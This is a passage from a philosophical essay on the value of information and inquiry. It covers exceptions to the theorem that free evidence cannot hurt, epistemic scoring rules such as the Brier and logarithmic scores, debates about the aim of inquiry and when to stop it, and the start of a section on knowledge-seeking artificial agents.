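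Other people's reactions can make information harmful too. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* uses a game by the economist Martin Osborne, retold here with boxes. Anna can trust Ben or play safe, which gets her 1 whatever he does. Ben can share, or he can grab one of two boxes, one full and one empty. If Anna trusts him and he shares, they get 2 each. If she trusts him and he grabs the full box, he gets 3 and she gets nothing. If he grabs the empty one, neither gets anything. If Ben doesn't know which box is full, grabbing would average only 1.5, so he shares. If Anna knows he has found out, she expects him to grab and plays safe, which leaves him with at most 1.5. Ben would be better off if he had never looked, or if he had looked in secret.

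Some agents give extra weight to bad outcomes. Lara Buchak defends a theory that allows this, risk-weighted expected utility. It also allows a pattern of choice that Maurice Allais described. In a lottery with 100 tickets, many people prefer £1 million for certain to a gamble that pays £1 million on tickets 1 to 89, nothing on ticket 90 and £5 million on tickets 91 to 100. But if tickets 1 to 89 pay nothing in both options, the same people prefer a 10% chance of £5 million to an 11% chance of £1 million.

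Suppose someone offers to tell such a person whether her ticket is above 89. If it is, both choices become a choice between a sure million and ten chances in eleven of five million. If she would then choose the gamble, the information would lead her, in the first choice, to take the gamble she now wants to avoid. If she would then choose the sure million, the information would lead her, in the second choice, to give up the gamble she now prefers. So she will want to refuse the information before one of the two choices.

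In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), Buchak accepts that it can be rational not to look for more evidence, because the possible gains may not make up for the risk of being misled. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) go further, arguing that if this kind of risk avoidance is rational, avoiding evidence can even be commendable from a purely epistemic standpoint. One could also conclude that the theory permitting such risk avoidance is wrong, since refusing free information seems at least as odd as the choices the theory was meant to allow.

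The last exception concerns agents whose credences are ranges rather than single numbers. Wheeler's credence that Germany will win the next World Cup runs from 0.1 to 0.9. Someone tosses a fair coin, and Wheeler considers a bet that wins €1 if the coin and the team match (heads and a German win, or tails and no German win) and loses €1 otherwise. His credence in a match is exactly one half, because the coin is fair and has nothing to do with football. The bet is worth €0, which is better than paying €0.50 to get out of it.

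But once he sees the coin, his credence in a match spreads to the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9, whichever way it landed. If he judges options by their worst-case expectation, the bet is now worth −€0.80, so he pays the €0.50. Since he can foresee this, he would rather not see the coin. He could avoid the problem by resolving in advance to keep the bet and sticking to it, but a decision rule based only on his current credences doesn't allow for that.

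This exception may matter more for open-ended inquiry than the others. Someone working at the edge of what is known will often have no sharp credences about what she will find, and forcing her to choose exact numbers wouldn't make her better informed. London and Mohseni note that the theorem can also fail when there are infinitely many possibilities, for some ways of spreading credence over them, such as giving every whole number the same credence.

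### How curious can such an agent be?

An agent that values information only as a means can still be curious about a great deal, because it doesn't have to know which decision the information will help with. Pettigrew shows that the theorem still holds when the agent is unsure what choice it will face, provided that it also updates its credences when it finds out. A company can therefore have good reason to map a region before it knows what it will build there. The information can also come from another person, which is one reason an AI system might defer to a human who knows something it doesn't.

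An agent can also value information more when it has more to decide, but only if the decisions are separate. De Lara (2026) proves in *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* that all information is worth at least as much in one decision problem as in a second if and only if the first is equivalent to the second plus an independent problem, with the payoffs added together.

Extra options within a single decision can have the opposite effect. Suppose that in the coin game the agent may also bet only that the first coin landed tails, winning $10 if the second landed heads and $15 if it landed tails. This bet is worth $5.75 without any questions. Before this option was added, the agent could expect the same amount after asking about the second coin, so that question is now worth nothing.

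The account fits engineers testing a bridge or doctors ordering a scan, who usually want to know something because they have a decision to make. It fits much less well when no decision depends on the answer. In the original coin game, an agent that has heard that the second coin landed heads thinks the first is equally likely to have landed either way, and it will win $10 or nothing depending on which. No answer would improve its prediction, so it wouldn't pay a cent to find out early, though many people in its position would be eager to know.

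Someone who wonders how the universe began probably doesn't expect the answer to affect any decision she will ever make. Like a window counter who keeps counting after the client cancels, she seems to want the answer for its own sake. To model her, we would have to give knowledge a utility of its own, as Graham Oddie did in 1997 when he proved a version of the theorem about the accuracy of beliefs.

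## Can knowing be given a value of its own?

An epistemic utility function scores an agent's credences, or degrees of belief, relative to a possible state of the world. The score is higher the better those credences would be if the world were in that state. It doesn't depend on what the agent does with its beliefs. Most philosophers who use these functions measure accuracy alone, so an agent scores well if its credences are near 1 in true claims and near 0 in false ones.

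### Scoring rules

The best-known measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which forecasters also use to grade predictions of rain. It counts a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, and the penalty for a credence is its squared distance from that number. Someone with credence 0.7 in rain gets a penalty of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't. For several claims, we can add the penalties:

$$\text{Penalty}(c, w) = \sum_{X} \big(c(X) - w(X)\big)^2$$

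Here $c(X)$ is the agent's credence in claim $X$, and $w(X)$ is 1 if $X$ is true in world $w$ and 0 if it is false.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the agent's credence in whichever answer is true. In the same example it is about −0.36 if it rains and −1.20 if it doesn't. The two rules differ most when the agent is certain of a falsehood, which gets a Brier penalty of 1 but a logarithmic score of minus infinity.

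Squaring the distances in the Brier score avoids a strange consequence of using plain distance. Levinstein (2018), in *An objection of varying importance to epistemic utility theory*, imagines drawing a ball at random from an urn with one red, one green and one blue ball. The sensible credence in each color is 1/3. Whichever ball is drawn, the plain distances from the truth add up to 4/3. An agent with credence 0 in all three colors gets a total of only 1, so it does better by ruling out every possible result. With squared distances, the sensible credences do better, with a total of 2/3 compared with 1.

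A score is strictly proper if any agent whose credences obey the laws of probability expects its own credences to score better than any others it could have. The Brier score passes this test. If an agent's credence in a claim is $p$, the penalty it expects from having credence $x$ instead is

$$p(1-x)^2 + (1-p)x^2 = (x-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

which is smallest when $x = p$. The logarithmic score is strictly proper too. The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed a simpler rule, on which a credence of $x$ in a true answer is worth $x$, and this rule fails. Someone with credence 0.8 that a coin will land tails would expect 0.68 from keeping that credence and 0.8 from becoming certain.

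### Free evidence again

In the coin game, an agent that had heard the second coin landed heads had no use for the answer about the first. But its credence that the first coin landed heads was one half, so it expected a Brier penalty of 0.25, which the answer would have reduced to 0. If the agent cared about accuracy, it would have a reason to ask.

In *Conditionalization, cogency, and cognitive value*, Oddie (1997) proved that this holds in general. Suppose an agent can learn for free which of several mutually exclusive answers is true, and its epistemic utility function is strictly proper. Then learning the answer never lowers the agent's expected epistemic utility, and raises it if some answer the agent thinks possible would change its credences, even if no answer would change its actions.

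The proof relies on the score being strictly proper. After learning an answer that changes its credences, the agent therefore expects its new credences to score better than its old ones. This is true of every such answer, so it is also true on average, and the agent can work out that average before it asks.

Pettigrew explains why an agent can expect its own credences to do better than any specific alternative and still want to replace them. If the agent asks a question, its new credences will depend on the answer, so they will tend to fit the facts.

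As with decisions, true evidence can do harm in a particular case. Pettigrew supposes that someone has credence 0.1 in sun, 0.4 in wind and 0.5 in rain, and that it is sunny. She learns that it isn't raining, so her credences become 0.2 in sun and 0.8 in wind. Her total Brier penalty rises from 1.22 to 1.28, because most of the credence she took from rain went to wind. But before she asked, she could expect the total to fall from 0.58 to 0.16.

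Myrvold's *Epistemic Values and the Value of Learning* (2010) reaches the same conclusion from a stability condition on epistemic values, which Myrvold defends as a matter of coherence over time. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism*, Myrvold's version also covers agents that don't update on a definite statement, as long as they trust their later credences.

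An agent can care about both accuracy and other things if it has an exchange rate between them. For example, we can model the window counter whose client cancels as someone who keeps counting as long as she values the accuracy she expects to gain more than the rest of the afternoon.

### Which question is better?

Pérez Carballo uses epistemic utility to compare questions. Suppose someone will toss a coin three times. The coin is either fair or biased, with an 80% chance of landing tails on each toss if biased. An inquirer can find out either whether the coin is biased or how the first toss will land. Each answer is evidence about the other, so it isn't obvious which question she should choose. The table gives the expected gain in accuracy from each.

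| Credence that the coin is biased | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier: is it biased? | 0.040 | 0.092 | 0.110 | 0.092 | 0.040 |
| Brier: first toss? | 0.105 | 0.086 | 0.086 | 0.097 | 0.124 |
| Logarithmic: is it biased? | 0.325 | 0.611 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.325 |
| Logarithmic: first toss? | 0.691 | 0.677 | 0.647 | 0.602 | 0.539 |

With either score, she should ask about the bias when she is evenly split on it and about the toss when she is nearly sure of the bias. (With the logarithmic score, the value of a question is a measure of how uncertain she is about the answer, which in bits is the information gain that some artificial agents seek.) But at 0.3 the Brier score favors the question about the bias and the logarithmic score favors the one about the toss, and at 0.7 it is the other way round. Pérez Carballo found that the two scores agreed in 35 of 45 variations.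 In the other ten, since both scoring rules are proper, the goal of seeking accuracy doesn't determine what to ask until someone picks one of them.

Pérez Carballo's main objection to using accuracy alone is that it ignores how much an answer would explain. Suppose the possible bias is toward heads, the inquirer starts with credence 0.5 that the coin is biased, and four of five tosses land heads. Her credence that it is biased rises to about 0.72. Suppose she also has the same credence that the coin is five days old, and thinks its age is unrelated to its bias. Asking whether the coin is biased and asking whether it is five days old then have the same expected gain in accuracy, on any score that treats all claims alike. But the question about bias seems better, because a bias would help explain the four heads and the coin's age would explain nothing.

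### Adding explanation and content

Pérez Carballo's solution is to give more weight to accuracy about claims that would contribute more to explaining some chosen fact. If we score only these two claims and give the one about bias twice the weight, the question about bias is worth about 0.4 and the question about age 0.2. Fixed positive weights keep the Brier score strictly proper, because the agent still expects their own credence in each claim to score best.

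Pérez Carballo measures a claim's explanatory contribution by how easily the fact it explains could have failed to occur if the claim is true. In one example, a professor prints her students' papers, drops the pile on her desk without looking, and finds the next day that it is all copies of a colleague's paper. Perhaps the whole department was printing that paper at the same moment and she picked up the wrong pile. Or perhaps the colleague, impatient for comments, got the custodian to let her in and swapped the piles. Suppose the two stories are equally likely and each would explain the pile. In the first, a few seconds' difference at the printer would have changed the result. In the second, the professor would have found those copies almost no matter what, so accuracy about the second story should count for more.

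The measure is the share of background conditions whose absence would have made no difference to the fact, if the claim is true. (The formula in the paper makes the weight shrink as this share grows, which has the opposite of the intended effect. A weight of one plus the share would work.)

Isaac Levi had added a different value to truth in 1967. Levi considered which answer an inquirer should accept, and thought that she wants relief from ignorance as well as truth. Otherwise she could play safe by accepting only what is bound to be true. As Olsson (2006), in *Potential Answers*, presents the theory, the value of accepting an answer $A$ is equivalent to

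$$Q(A) - q\,M(A)$$

where $Q(A)$ is her credence in the answer, $M(A)$ is higher the less the answer rules out, and $q$, between 0 and 1, is her boldness.

In Olsson's example, a liquid will turn red, white or blue, with probabilities 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01. Each color contributes 1/3 to $M$. If $q$ is 0.3, accepting "red" is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and accepting "red or white" is worth 0.99 − 0.2 = 0.79, so the inquirer should accept "red" without doing the experiment. If $q$ is 0.2, "red or white" is worth about 0.86 and "red" about 0.83, so she should accept "red or white". In effect, she rejects any color whose probability is below a third of $q$, her boldness. Levi allowed boldness to vary between inquirers.

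Levi's measure of content depends only on how many possibilities an answer excludes. "Red" and "blue" have the same content, even if one would reveal how the reaction works and the other would be a curiosity. An agent that wanted to understand chemistry would need a measure closer to Pérez Carballo's weights.

### Can understanding be scored?

An inquirer who values only accuracy still has some reason to seek unification. Suppose she has credence 0.5 in a law. If the law holds, a hundred predictions are all true, and if it doesn't, each has an even chance of being true. Her credence in each prediction is therefore 0.75. Finding out whether the law holds lowers her expected Brier penalty by 0.25 for the law itself and by 6.25 for the predictions. The total, 6.5, is 26 times what she would gain by settling an isolated question on which she is evenly split.

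But the figure depends on how many predictions are on the list. A law about beetles would score higher than a law about gravity if the list had enough predictions about beetles.

Depth is harder to measure. Pérez Carballo's measure needs a particular fact to explain and a set of background conditions, which context has to supply. Pérez Carballo acknowledges that it also handles improbable events badly. For example, John's untreated syphilis at least partly explains his paresis. But most people with syphilis never develop paresis, so John could easily have escaped it, and by this measure his syphilis explains very little.

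Understanding also requires more than having the right credences in a list of claims. A student could get a perfect score by memorizing the law and all hundred predictions, without seeing how the predictions follow from the law. Adding claims about what would have happened if things had been different would probably expose many such students, but one who had memorized those claims too might still pass. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value* notes that it is natural to rank understanding above knowledge and true belief, but that philosophers disagree about whether it is more valuable and, if so, why.

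Someone also has to set the weights. Levinstein imagines that Bob writes a Wikipedia article on the history of his front lawn, including the height of the grass and the mowers he has used. Everything in it is true, but the editors reject it as unimportant. Goldman would count accuracy only on questions that interest the agent, in which case the lawn counts for Bob. That is a reasonable way to describe Bob, since we can learn his weights by watching what he looks into. It is less helpful for working out what "understanding the universe" requires, because the mathematics works equally well with any positive weights. Epistemic utility theory therefore doesn't provide the weights, which would make up most of the content of such a goal.

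The weights may also need to change with the facts. Lyndon Johnson nearly lost his second campaign for the Senate, and Levinstein points out that if he had lost, five volumes about his life would not be worth knowing. Suppose a reader doesn't know whether Johnson became president, and cares three times as much about his boyhood if he did. She has credence 0.4 that he was an ambitious boy and became president, 0.4 that he was neither, and 0.1 in each of the two mixed cases. Her credence that he was ambitious is therefore 0.5. But with these weights she would expect the lowest penalty from a credence of

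$$\frac{3(0.4) + 0.1}{3(0.4) + 0.1 + 3(0.1) + 0.4} = 0.65$$

The score is no longer proper, so Oddie's proof doesn't apply to it. Levinstein proves that this problem is general. If a proper score adds up smooth, truth-rewarding scores for individual claims, it can't let a claim's importance depend on other facts. We could let the reader's credences follow her evidence and use the changing weights only to choose what she investigates. But if she could adjust her own beliefs, she would have a reason to move that credence to 0.65. This is a serious limitation for open-ended inquiry, since inquirers often discover what is important only as they go along.

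### One falsehood for many truths

If accuracy is a quantity to maximize, an agent should be willing to give up some of it to gain more overall. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Richard Fumerton's example of a researcher who has no evidence that God exists but believes it anyway, because this makes a large grant from a religious agency more likely. The grant would lead to many true and interesting beliefs, but most people would still call the belief in God unjustified.

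Konek and Levinstein's *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* describes a case devised by Hilary Greaves. Emily sees a child playing on the grass, and ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If she is certain that the first child is there, each of the ten has an even chance of coming out. If she can make herself certain that the first child isn't there, all ten will come out, and she can be certain of that too. If she believes what she sees, her Brier penalty is 0 for the first child and 0.25 for each of the others, or 2.5 in total. If she gives up that true belief so that she can predict the others perfectly, her total penalty is only 1.

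In *Accuracy and the Imps*, Joyce and Weatherson (2019) reply that these eleven claims are a biased selection. Emily's credences also commit her to a credence in every combination of the claims, such as that the first and second children are both outside. Over the 2,048 complete descriptions of who is outside, the honest Emily's penalty is just under 1 and the bribed Emily's is 2, because the bribed Emily is certain of a false description. She is also about twice as inaccurate over all the claims we can build from these descriptions.

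This reply works against Greaves's bribe but not every bribe. Joyce and Weatherson concede that an agent could gain by raising a well-founded credence from 0.9 to 0.91 if this made some other uncertain claim sure to be true. Their general proof also assumes that all claims count equally. If Emily cares about the eleven children and hardly at all about the combinations, she again does better by taking the bribe. So anyone who gives important truths more weight than trivial ones, as a model of understanding seems to require, can't rely on this reply.

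Konek and Levinstein separate beliefs from acts. They count a belief as good if it fits the world, but not for making the world fit it. The bribed Emily is irrational by this standard, since she knows that other credences would be more accurate than hers. But they agree that if accuracy is all Emily wants, taking the bribe is the best way to get it. They defend accuracy as a standard for judging beliefs, but an agent with accuracy as its goal has to choose acts, so it would take the bribe. Levi avoids cases like the grant by ignoring the later effects of accepting an answer, but an agent can't plan an inquiry without considering the effects of its acts.

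Some philosophers accept such trades and try to explain why they seem wrong. That is easier for the grant than for an example in Carr's *Interventions in inquiry* (2025). A biologist finds an isolated miniature ecosystem whose plants and fungi will change unpredictably. She can observe it and remain uncertain about most of what happens, or burn it to ash and predict its future almost perfectly. Burning it gives her higher expected accuracy. She might also lose the chance to discover general laws, which settle many other questions, but Carr replies that we can suppose many similar ecosystems would reveal the same laws. Even then, good inquiry surely doesn't require her to burn this one.

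Carr discusses, but doesn't endorse, a rule that would count accuracy only about claims that the agent's acts can't influence. The biologist would get no credit for predicting that the ecosystem will be ash, though she could get credit for learning how its fate depends on what she does. The rule is meant for acts of inquiry rather than beliefs, but if we applied it to Emily, her accuracy about the ten children in the summerhouse wouldn't count, and she would have no reason to deny that there is a child in front of her. The rule wouldn't stop the researcher from taking the grant, because nobody's acts can change most of the truths that the grant would pay to discover.

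## Does inquiry have an aim, and when should it stop?

Scoring an inquirer's credences doesn't determine when she has inquired enough. Philosophers have approached that problem by asking what inquiry aims at. Some describe a target, such as knowing the answer, and an agent that wanted only to reach it might finish. Others describe something an inquirer can nearly always have more of, and an agent that wanted more of it might always have a reason to continue.

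### Knowing the answer

The most popular view is that someone who inquires into a question aims to know its answer. Beddor rejects this view in *Inquiry Beyond Knowledge* but explains its appeal with an example. The detective Hercule Poirot finds clues at a murder scene that point to the butler, and he keeps investigating. If inquiry aims at knowledge, he is entitled to stop when he knows who did it. The view would also explain why we care about knowledge, since it would entitle us to stop looking.

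Christoph Kelp has developed the view furthest. In the online discussion following Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, Thorstad reports that Kelp defends it by arguing that it would explain a lot, including the special value of knowledge and understanding. The way people talk also supports the view. Falbo's *Inquiry for the Mistaken and Confused* discusses the sentence "I know Mario collects coins, but does Mario collect coins?", which sounds absurd. Some philosophers explain this by a norm against inquiring into what one already knows.

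But people who know an answer can still have a reason to check it. Beddor imagines a student, Tess, who knows from studying that the Western Roman Empire fell in 476, though she isn't certain she has the date right. Her teacher announces that the date will be on today's test and gives the class five minutes to review, and Tess has her textbook in front of her. Beddor put a simplified version of the case to 100 people online, and 90 of them chose the answer that Tess should check over the answer that there is no point because she already knows. This is only mild evidence about the aim of inquiry, since Tess has a test to pass and checking takes almost no effort. Beddor, though, thinks she should check even if she isn't taking the class for credit.

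One could reply that Tess stops knowing the date once she has a good reason to check it. Beddor answers, following Anderson and Hawthorne, that on this view the teacher could restore her knowledge by announcing a $10,000 fee for looking in the book, and take it away by admitting the fee was a joke. A better reply is that Tess has done well enough once she knows, so checking is optional. Beddor finds this the most promising defense, but it requires giving up the claim that people shouldn't inquire into what they already know.

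We can instead turn the view into a utility function that gives 1 if Tess knows the date and 0 if she doesn't. Tess can know the date without being certain that she knows it. If her credence that she knows it is 0.95, her expected utility is 0.95. Opening the textbook would raise it to nearly 1, so an agent with this utility function would check. Tess's case therefore counts against having agents stop inquiring once they know the answer, but not against making knowledge what they maximize.

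A target therefore doesn't by itself give a maximizer a stopping point. The agent will keep checking that it has reached the target as long as checking has no downside and makes it any more confident. We could instead tell it to stop once it is 95% sure that it knows, but that rule doesn't follow from maximizing this function.

### Having the best credences

On Beddor's view, inquiry aims to make one's credence in the answer as epistemically valuable as possible. Suppose Tess knows the date she was looking for, and her credence in it is 0.96. A credence of 0.99 would be more accurate, so if accuracy is even part of what makes a credence valuable, she hasn't achieved the aim. Someone who wants to keep knowledge as the aim could say that knowing requires certainty, but then people would know very little.

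Accuracy is then a quantity that inquiry can raise. On a single question, it is highest when the inquirer is certain of the true answer, but few inquirers get there. How much accuracy she can expect to gain depends on how uncertain she is. Tess's expected Brier penalty is 0.96 × 0.04, or about 0.038, so that is the most she can expect to gain by checking the date. If she is evenly split on some claim about the Second Punic War, finding out whether it is true would gain her 0.25, more than six times as much. She might therefore improve her accuracy more by investigating that claim instead of the date. Beddor accepts this, and concludes only that Tess has some reason to check the date, a reason that a better use of the five minutes could outweigh.

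### Improving on a confused question

Some questions have no true answer. In Falbo's example, Gertrude wonders why Bertrand Russell quit smoking. Perhaps it was for his health, or because his wife couldn't stand the smell, or because it interfered with his philosophy. In fact he never quit, so there is no true answer for Gertrude to know or to raise her credence in.

Some philosophers conclude that Gertrude shouldn't be inquiring into why Russell quit, because people should inquire only into questions that they know have a true answer. Falbo replies that inquiry is often the best way to discover that a question has no true answer. If Gertrude has strong but misleading evidence that Russell quit, she does nothing wrong by looking into his reasons, and she may learn that he had none. Falbo proposes a weaker requirement, that people shouldn't inquire into a question if it's rational for them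 to be sure that inquiring won't improve their epistemic position on it. Improvements include gaining a deeper understanding, becoming more confident in the answer, resolving a confusion, and losing a false belief. In *The Aim of Inquiry*, Archer (2021) treats improvement as the constitutive aim of inquiry, the aim that an activity must have to count as inquiry.

Beddor's account could fit Gertrude if we added "he never quit" to her list of possible answers, but she wouldn't add it herself if she took it for granted that he quit. Anyone trying to understand the universe will take many false things for granted, so Falbo's account suits open-ended inquiry better than the others.

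Falbo's account is much harder to turn into a utility function, because it lists kinds of improvement without fixing how much each one counts. If Gertrude could spend an afternoon either getting rid of a false belief about Russell or becoming surer of a true one, the account doesn't determine which would be better. Her preferences might be incomplete. The requirement would also seldom make anyone stop inquiring, since people can rarely be sure that more inquiry would do no good at all.

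### What the window counter may ignore

Friedman stays neutral in this dispute by using "figuring out" as a placeholder for whatever inquirers are after. The principle that inquirers ought to take the necessary means to figuring out their questions therefore applies whichever view is right. Friedman is inclined to require the best means, but the weaker requirement to take the necessary means already creates a puzzle.

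Suppose that on her way to Grand Central the counter saw someone walking a dog. She could now conclude that this person wasn't walking a peacock or a polar bear. She has excellent evidence for each conclusion, and epistemologists generally hold that this is enough to permit belief. But if she spends the hour drawing conclusions like these, she will lose count. By Friedman's principle she ought to keep counting and may not do anything that would prevent it, so the same beliefs seem to be both permitted and forbidden.

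Friedman thinks this conflict lies within epistemology, unlike the ordinary conflict between thinking and doing that arises when someone has to rescue a drowning child and has no time to work out whether 89 is prime. Friedman's reason is that a principle about how to get from ignorance to knowledge seems as epistemic as any principle about evidence. If both are epistemic, epistemology contradicts itself, and Friedman suspects that the familiar norms of belief will have to change.

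Steglich-Petersen, in *An Instrumentalist Unification of Zetetic and Epistemic Reasons* ("zetetic" means having to do with inquiry), agrees that they should change, but objects to Friedman's principle because wanting something doesn't create an obligation to pursue it. Someone who wants, for no good reason, to know how many blades of grass are on his lawn does nothing wrong if he doesn't count them. Steglich-Petersen proposes instead that if there is a reason to figure out a question, and an act has some chance of helping, then there is a reason to do the act. The strength of this reason depends on how strong the reason to figure out the question is and how likely the act is to help.

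Believing an answer can be one of these helpful acts, since figuring out a question partly consists in believing the true answer. Reasons for belief therefore come from reasons to settle questions. The person counting windows has a good reason to settle how many there are and hardly any reason to settle whether a stranger was walking a polar bear, so the conflict disappears. But this also seems to imply that overwhelming evidence for something of no interest gives her no reason to believe it, which many epistemologists would reject.

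If we represent the strength of the reason to settle a question as a utility and multiply it by the probability that an act will help settle it, the result is close to an expected utility. It also has the familiar problem that it can favor acts that settle a question by changing its answer. For example, a runner who wants to know whether she can finish a race could make sure of the answer by injuring her foot. Steglich-Petersen suggests that we could exclude such acts, a restriction much like the rule Carr discusses for the biologist who could burn her ecosystem.

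Thorstad, in *Inquiry and the epistemic* (2021), would revise neither set of norms, because they apply to different things. If Sherlock Holmes watches a bird flying strangely outside the window instead of listening to the witness he is interviewing, he inquires badly, but what he comes to believe about the bird may be perfectly rational. Ethics has similar cases. A woman named Mudge sees a child drowning, tosses a coin to decide whether to help, and saves the child when it lands heads. She does what she ought to do, but tossing a coin is a terrible way to decide.

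Other critics also think Friedman's revision goes too far. Domínguez, in *Unzipping the Zetetic Turn*, finds the case for merging the two sets of norms too weak. Falbo (2023), in *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?*, argues that norms of inquiry are practical rather than distinctively epistemic.

Thorstad's separation fits expected utility theory well, since an agent can let evidence determine its credences and use its utility function to choose what to investigate. Friedman's puzzle hardly arises for the usual ideal agent in formal models. That agent is logically omniscient, which means it already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so it has no conclusions about polar bears left to draw. The person counting faces the puzzle because thinking takes time and attention.

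### Inquirers with limited resources

Thorstad's *Inquiry Under Bounds* (2024) develops an account of rational inquiry for agents with limited time, memory and attention. On this account, inquiry needs no constitutive aim, and the right inquiry is the one expected to promote the most value, given the agent's evidence. According to *Inquiry under bounds (Part 3)*, an online summary of the account, the things valuable in themselves may include health and wealth as well as knowledge and understanding.

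Thorstad objects to a knowledge aim mainly because it makes the wrong trade-offs. *The zetetic turn and the procedural turn* describes a store's head of security who has seventeen hours of video of a suspected shoplifter. After one hour she has extremely convincing evidence of theft, but she watches the other sixteen anyway. Her belief is rational, but her inquiry is wasteful unless the stakes or her curiosity are unusually high.

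Conversely, a sensible inquiry can end in a belief that doesn't fit the inquirer's total evidence. Loeb is mildly curious whether Mainz has more people than Lübeck. The first two dozen facts he thinks of all favor Mainz, so he concludes that Mainz is larger, although the rest of what he knows happens to favor Lübeck. His method was sensible because it usually works and takes little effort. If he had to continue until he knew the answer, he might spend far more time on the question than it deserves.

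Beliefs can also cause problems after someone acquires them. *Inquiry under bounds (Part 4)* argues that agents should avoid junk beliefs because these waste effort, fill limited memory and make other things harder to recall. The theorem that free information can't lower expected utility doesn't account for these problems. Reasoning also takes effort. The rules of chess determine which moves are best, but nobody can calculate that far, so a player has to decide how much more thought a move is worth. *Inquiry under bounds (Part 5)* adds that simple rules of thumb sometimes work better than complex methods even when effort doesn't matter, because complex methods can fit chance patterns in the data too closely.

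In the Syndicate discussion, Alexandra Peláez asks what would then make inquiry distinctive. Someone who investigates a conspiracy theory may be wasting her time, but she can still investigate it well or badly, depending on whether she uses reliable sources and weighs the counterevidence. Thorstad replies that inquiry could have internal standards like these even if they don't determine how anyone ought to inquire.

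That is a reasonable answer for people, because it shows how to fit inquiry in with their many other goals. But an agent whose only final goal was to inquire well would need the internal standards in its utility function. Thorstad's account doesn't provide them, so it gives such an agent no target to reach or quantity to increase.

### Starting, stopping and reopening

Pettigrew defends what he calls a "totalizing" view, on which starting, continuing, stopping and reopening an inquiry are ordinary decisions, and an inquirer should do whichever has the highest expected utility. The utility may be practical, epistemic or a combination. He holds that there is nothing more to say about whether such decisions are rational. The view doesn't specify a utility function, so it applies equally to someone who wants knowledge, accuracy or money.

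Applying it requires care about which acts are available. A detective can't simply decide to carry out a two-week investigation, because too much could interrupt her. She can decide to view the crime scene, and when she values that step, she should consider how likely she is to take the next ones. An inquiry, like a course of dental treatment, can therefore be worth starting even if its early steps leave her worse off, provided she is confident enough that she will finish and an interruption halfway wouldn't do too much harm.

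An inquirer should stop when something else has a higher expected utility. Suppose she is searching twenty-four hours of security footage because she thinks a DNA test would be too expensive. If she learns that the test is cheap, she should abandon the footage. The same reasoning applies to reopening an inquiry. Beddor describes a scientist who knows from her own experiments that a drug makes mice hyperactive, and then receives an email with the data from a much larger study. Reading the data may well be worth an hour, even though running that study herself would have made little sense.

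Double-checking is a puzzle for anyone who thinks inquiry should end with knowledge. Pettigrew distinguishes two kinds, using examples from the philosopher Elise Woodard. In one, someone pulls on a door to check that it's locked, walks away, and comes back a minute later to pull again. The second pull provides new evidence, though it will almost certainly agree with the first. Suppose she thinks there is one chance in 10,000 that the door is still unlocked, that leaving it unlocked would cost her $50,000, and that a second pull would reveal the mistake half the time. The second pull is then worth $2.50, which is probably enough to justify walking a few steps back to the door.

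In the other kind of case, the inquirer wants to recover lost confidence. Suppose she packed hot sauce in her luggage three days ago and was 99% sure of it at the time. Now she has only the memory, which supports a credence of 90%. Opening the bag would have improved her expected Brier score by about 0.01 then and would improve it by 0.09 now, so it can make sense to look again even though she has learned nothing that casts doubt on whether she packed the sauce.

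People may also have reasons to return to a question that have nothing to do with confidence. *Inquiry*, a book chapter, argues that people can properly inquire into something they already know by deliberately using fewer resources than they have. For example, a mathematician who is certain of a theorem may look for a proof that doesn't use calculus. She can't become more accurate about whether the theorem is true, so a model of her inquiry would have to assign utility to something else, such as understanding why it is true.

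### Why evidence rarely runs out

A purely practical inquirer can run out of reasons to continue even if evidence is free, but someone who values accuracy for its own sake is in a different position. Suppose her credence in a claim is $p$, and a test has possible results $e_1, e_2, \ldots$ that would change it to $p_1, p_2, \ldots$. The amount by which she expects the test to reduce her Brier penalty is

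$$\text{Gain} = \sum_k P(e_k)\,(p_k - p)^2$$

Oddie's theorem implies that an inquirer expects a test to make her more accurate whenever some result she thinks possible would change her credence. Unless she is already certain, at least one conceivable test meets this condition, namely one that reveals the answer. That test may be too expensive, or nobody may know how to carry it out, but she would still expect to be more accurate after it.

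The gains do get smaller. Suppose her credence is 0.9 and she can run independent tests that each give the right result 80% of the time. The first test has an expected gain of about 0.015. If it supports the claim, her credence rises to about 0.97, and the second test has an expected gain of about 0.0015. If that also supports the claim, the expected gain from a third is about 0.0001. The expected gain never reaches zero, so her only reasons to stop are the resources testing takes and better uses of her time.

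Even a small cost per test will eventually end an inquiry into a single claim. Her expected gain from all future tests can't exceed her current expected penalty, $p(1-p)$, which is 0.09 in this example. If each test costs her as much as 0.001 of accuracy is worth, a plan that averages more than 90 tests can't be worth following. So an agent that cares about only one question will eventually stop if every test costs at least some fixed positive amount.

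This limit doesn't apply to open-ended inquiry, because each new question brings new uncertainty. An agent that wanted to understand the universe would often stop working on particular questions, but usually to start on others. To do this well, it would have to compare a small improvement on one question with a larger but less important improvement on another.

Pettigrew points out that people who think knowledge is what matters need such comparisons too. A detective who already knows that the suspect was at the crime scene could make that knowledge more secure, or she could look for a motive. A rule that only separates knowing from not knowing gives no extra value to knowing the same fact more securely. If she also cares about security, she needs some measure of its value, and she can no longer treat knowledge as just a target to reach.

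## What do agents built to seek information do?

One way to compare progress on different questions is to measure it in bits. Computer scientists have designed artificial agents whose utility functions use this measure, then proved or tested what such agents would do.

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) proposed an agent whose only goal is to explore its whole world as well as possible. It needs no teacher or external reward. Orseau places it halfway between Solomonoff induction and AIXI. Solomonoff induction is an ideal method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis and gives simpler ones more weight. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideally intelligent agent, predicts in the same way and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. A knowledge-seeking agent predicts and plans like AIXI, but its utility function rewards only learning about the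 environment. No real computer could run any of the three in full, so they are useful mainly as models of ideal behavior.

### Surprise and information gain

Suppose the agent has a set of hypotheses about its environment. Each hypothesis $\nu$ gives a probability $\nu(e)$ to the next observation $e$, and the agent has credence $w_\nu$ in the hypothesis. Overall, the agent expects $e$ with probability

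$$\xi(e) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(e)$$

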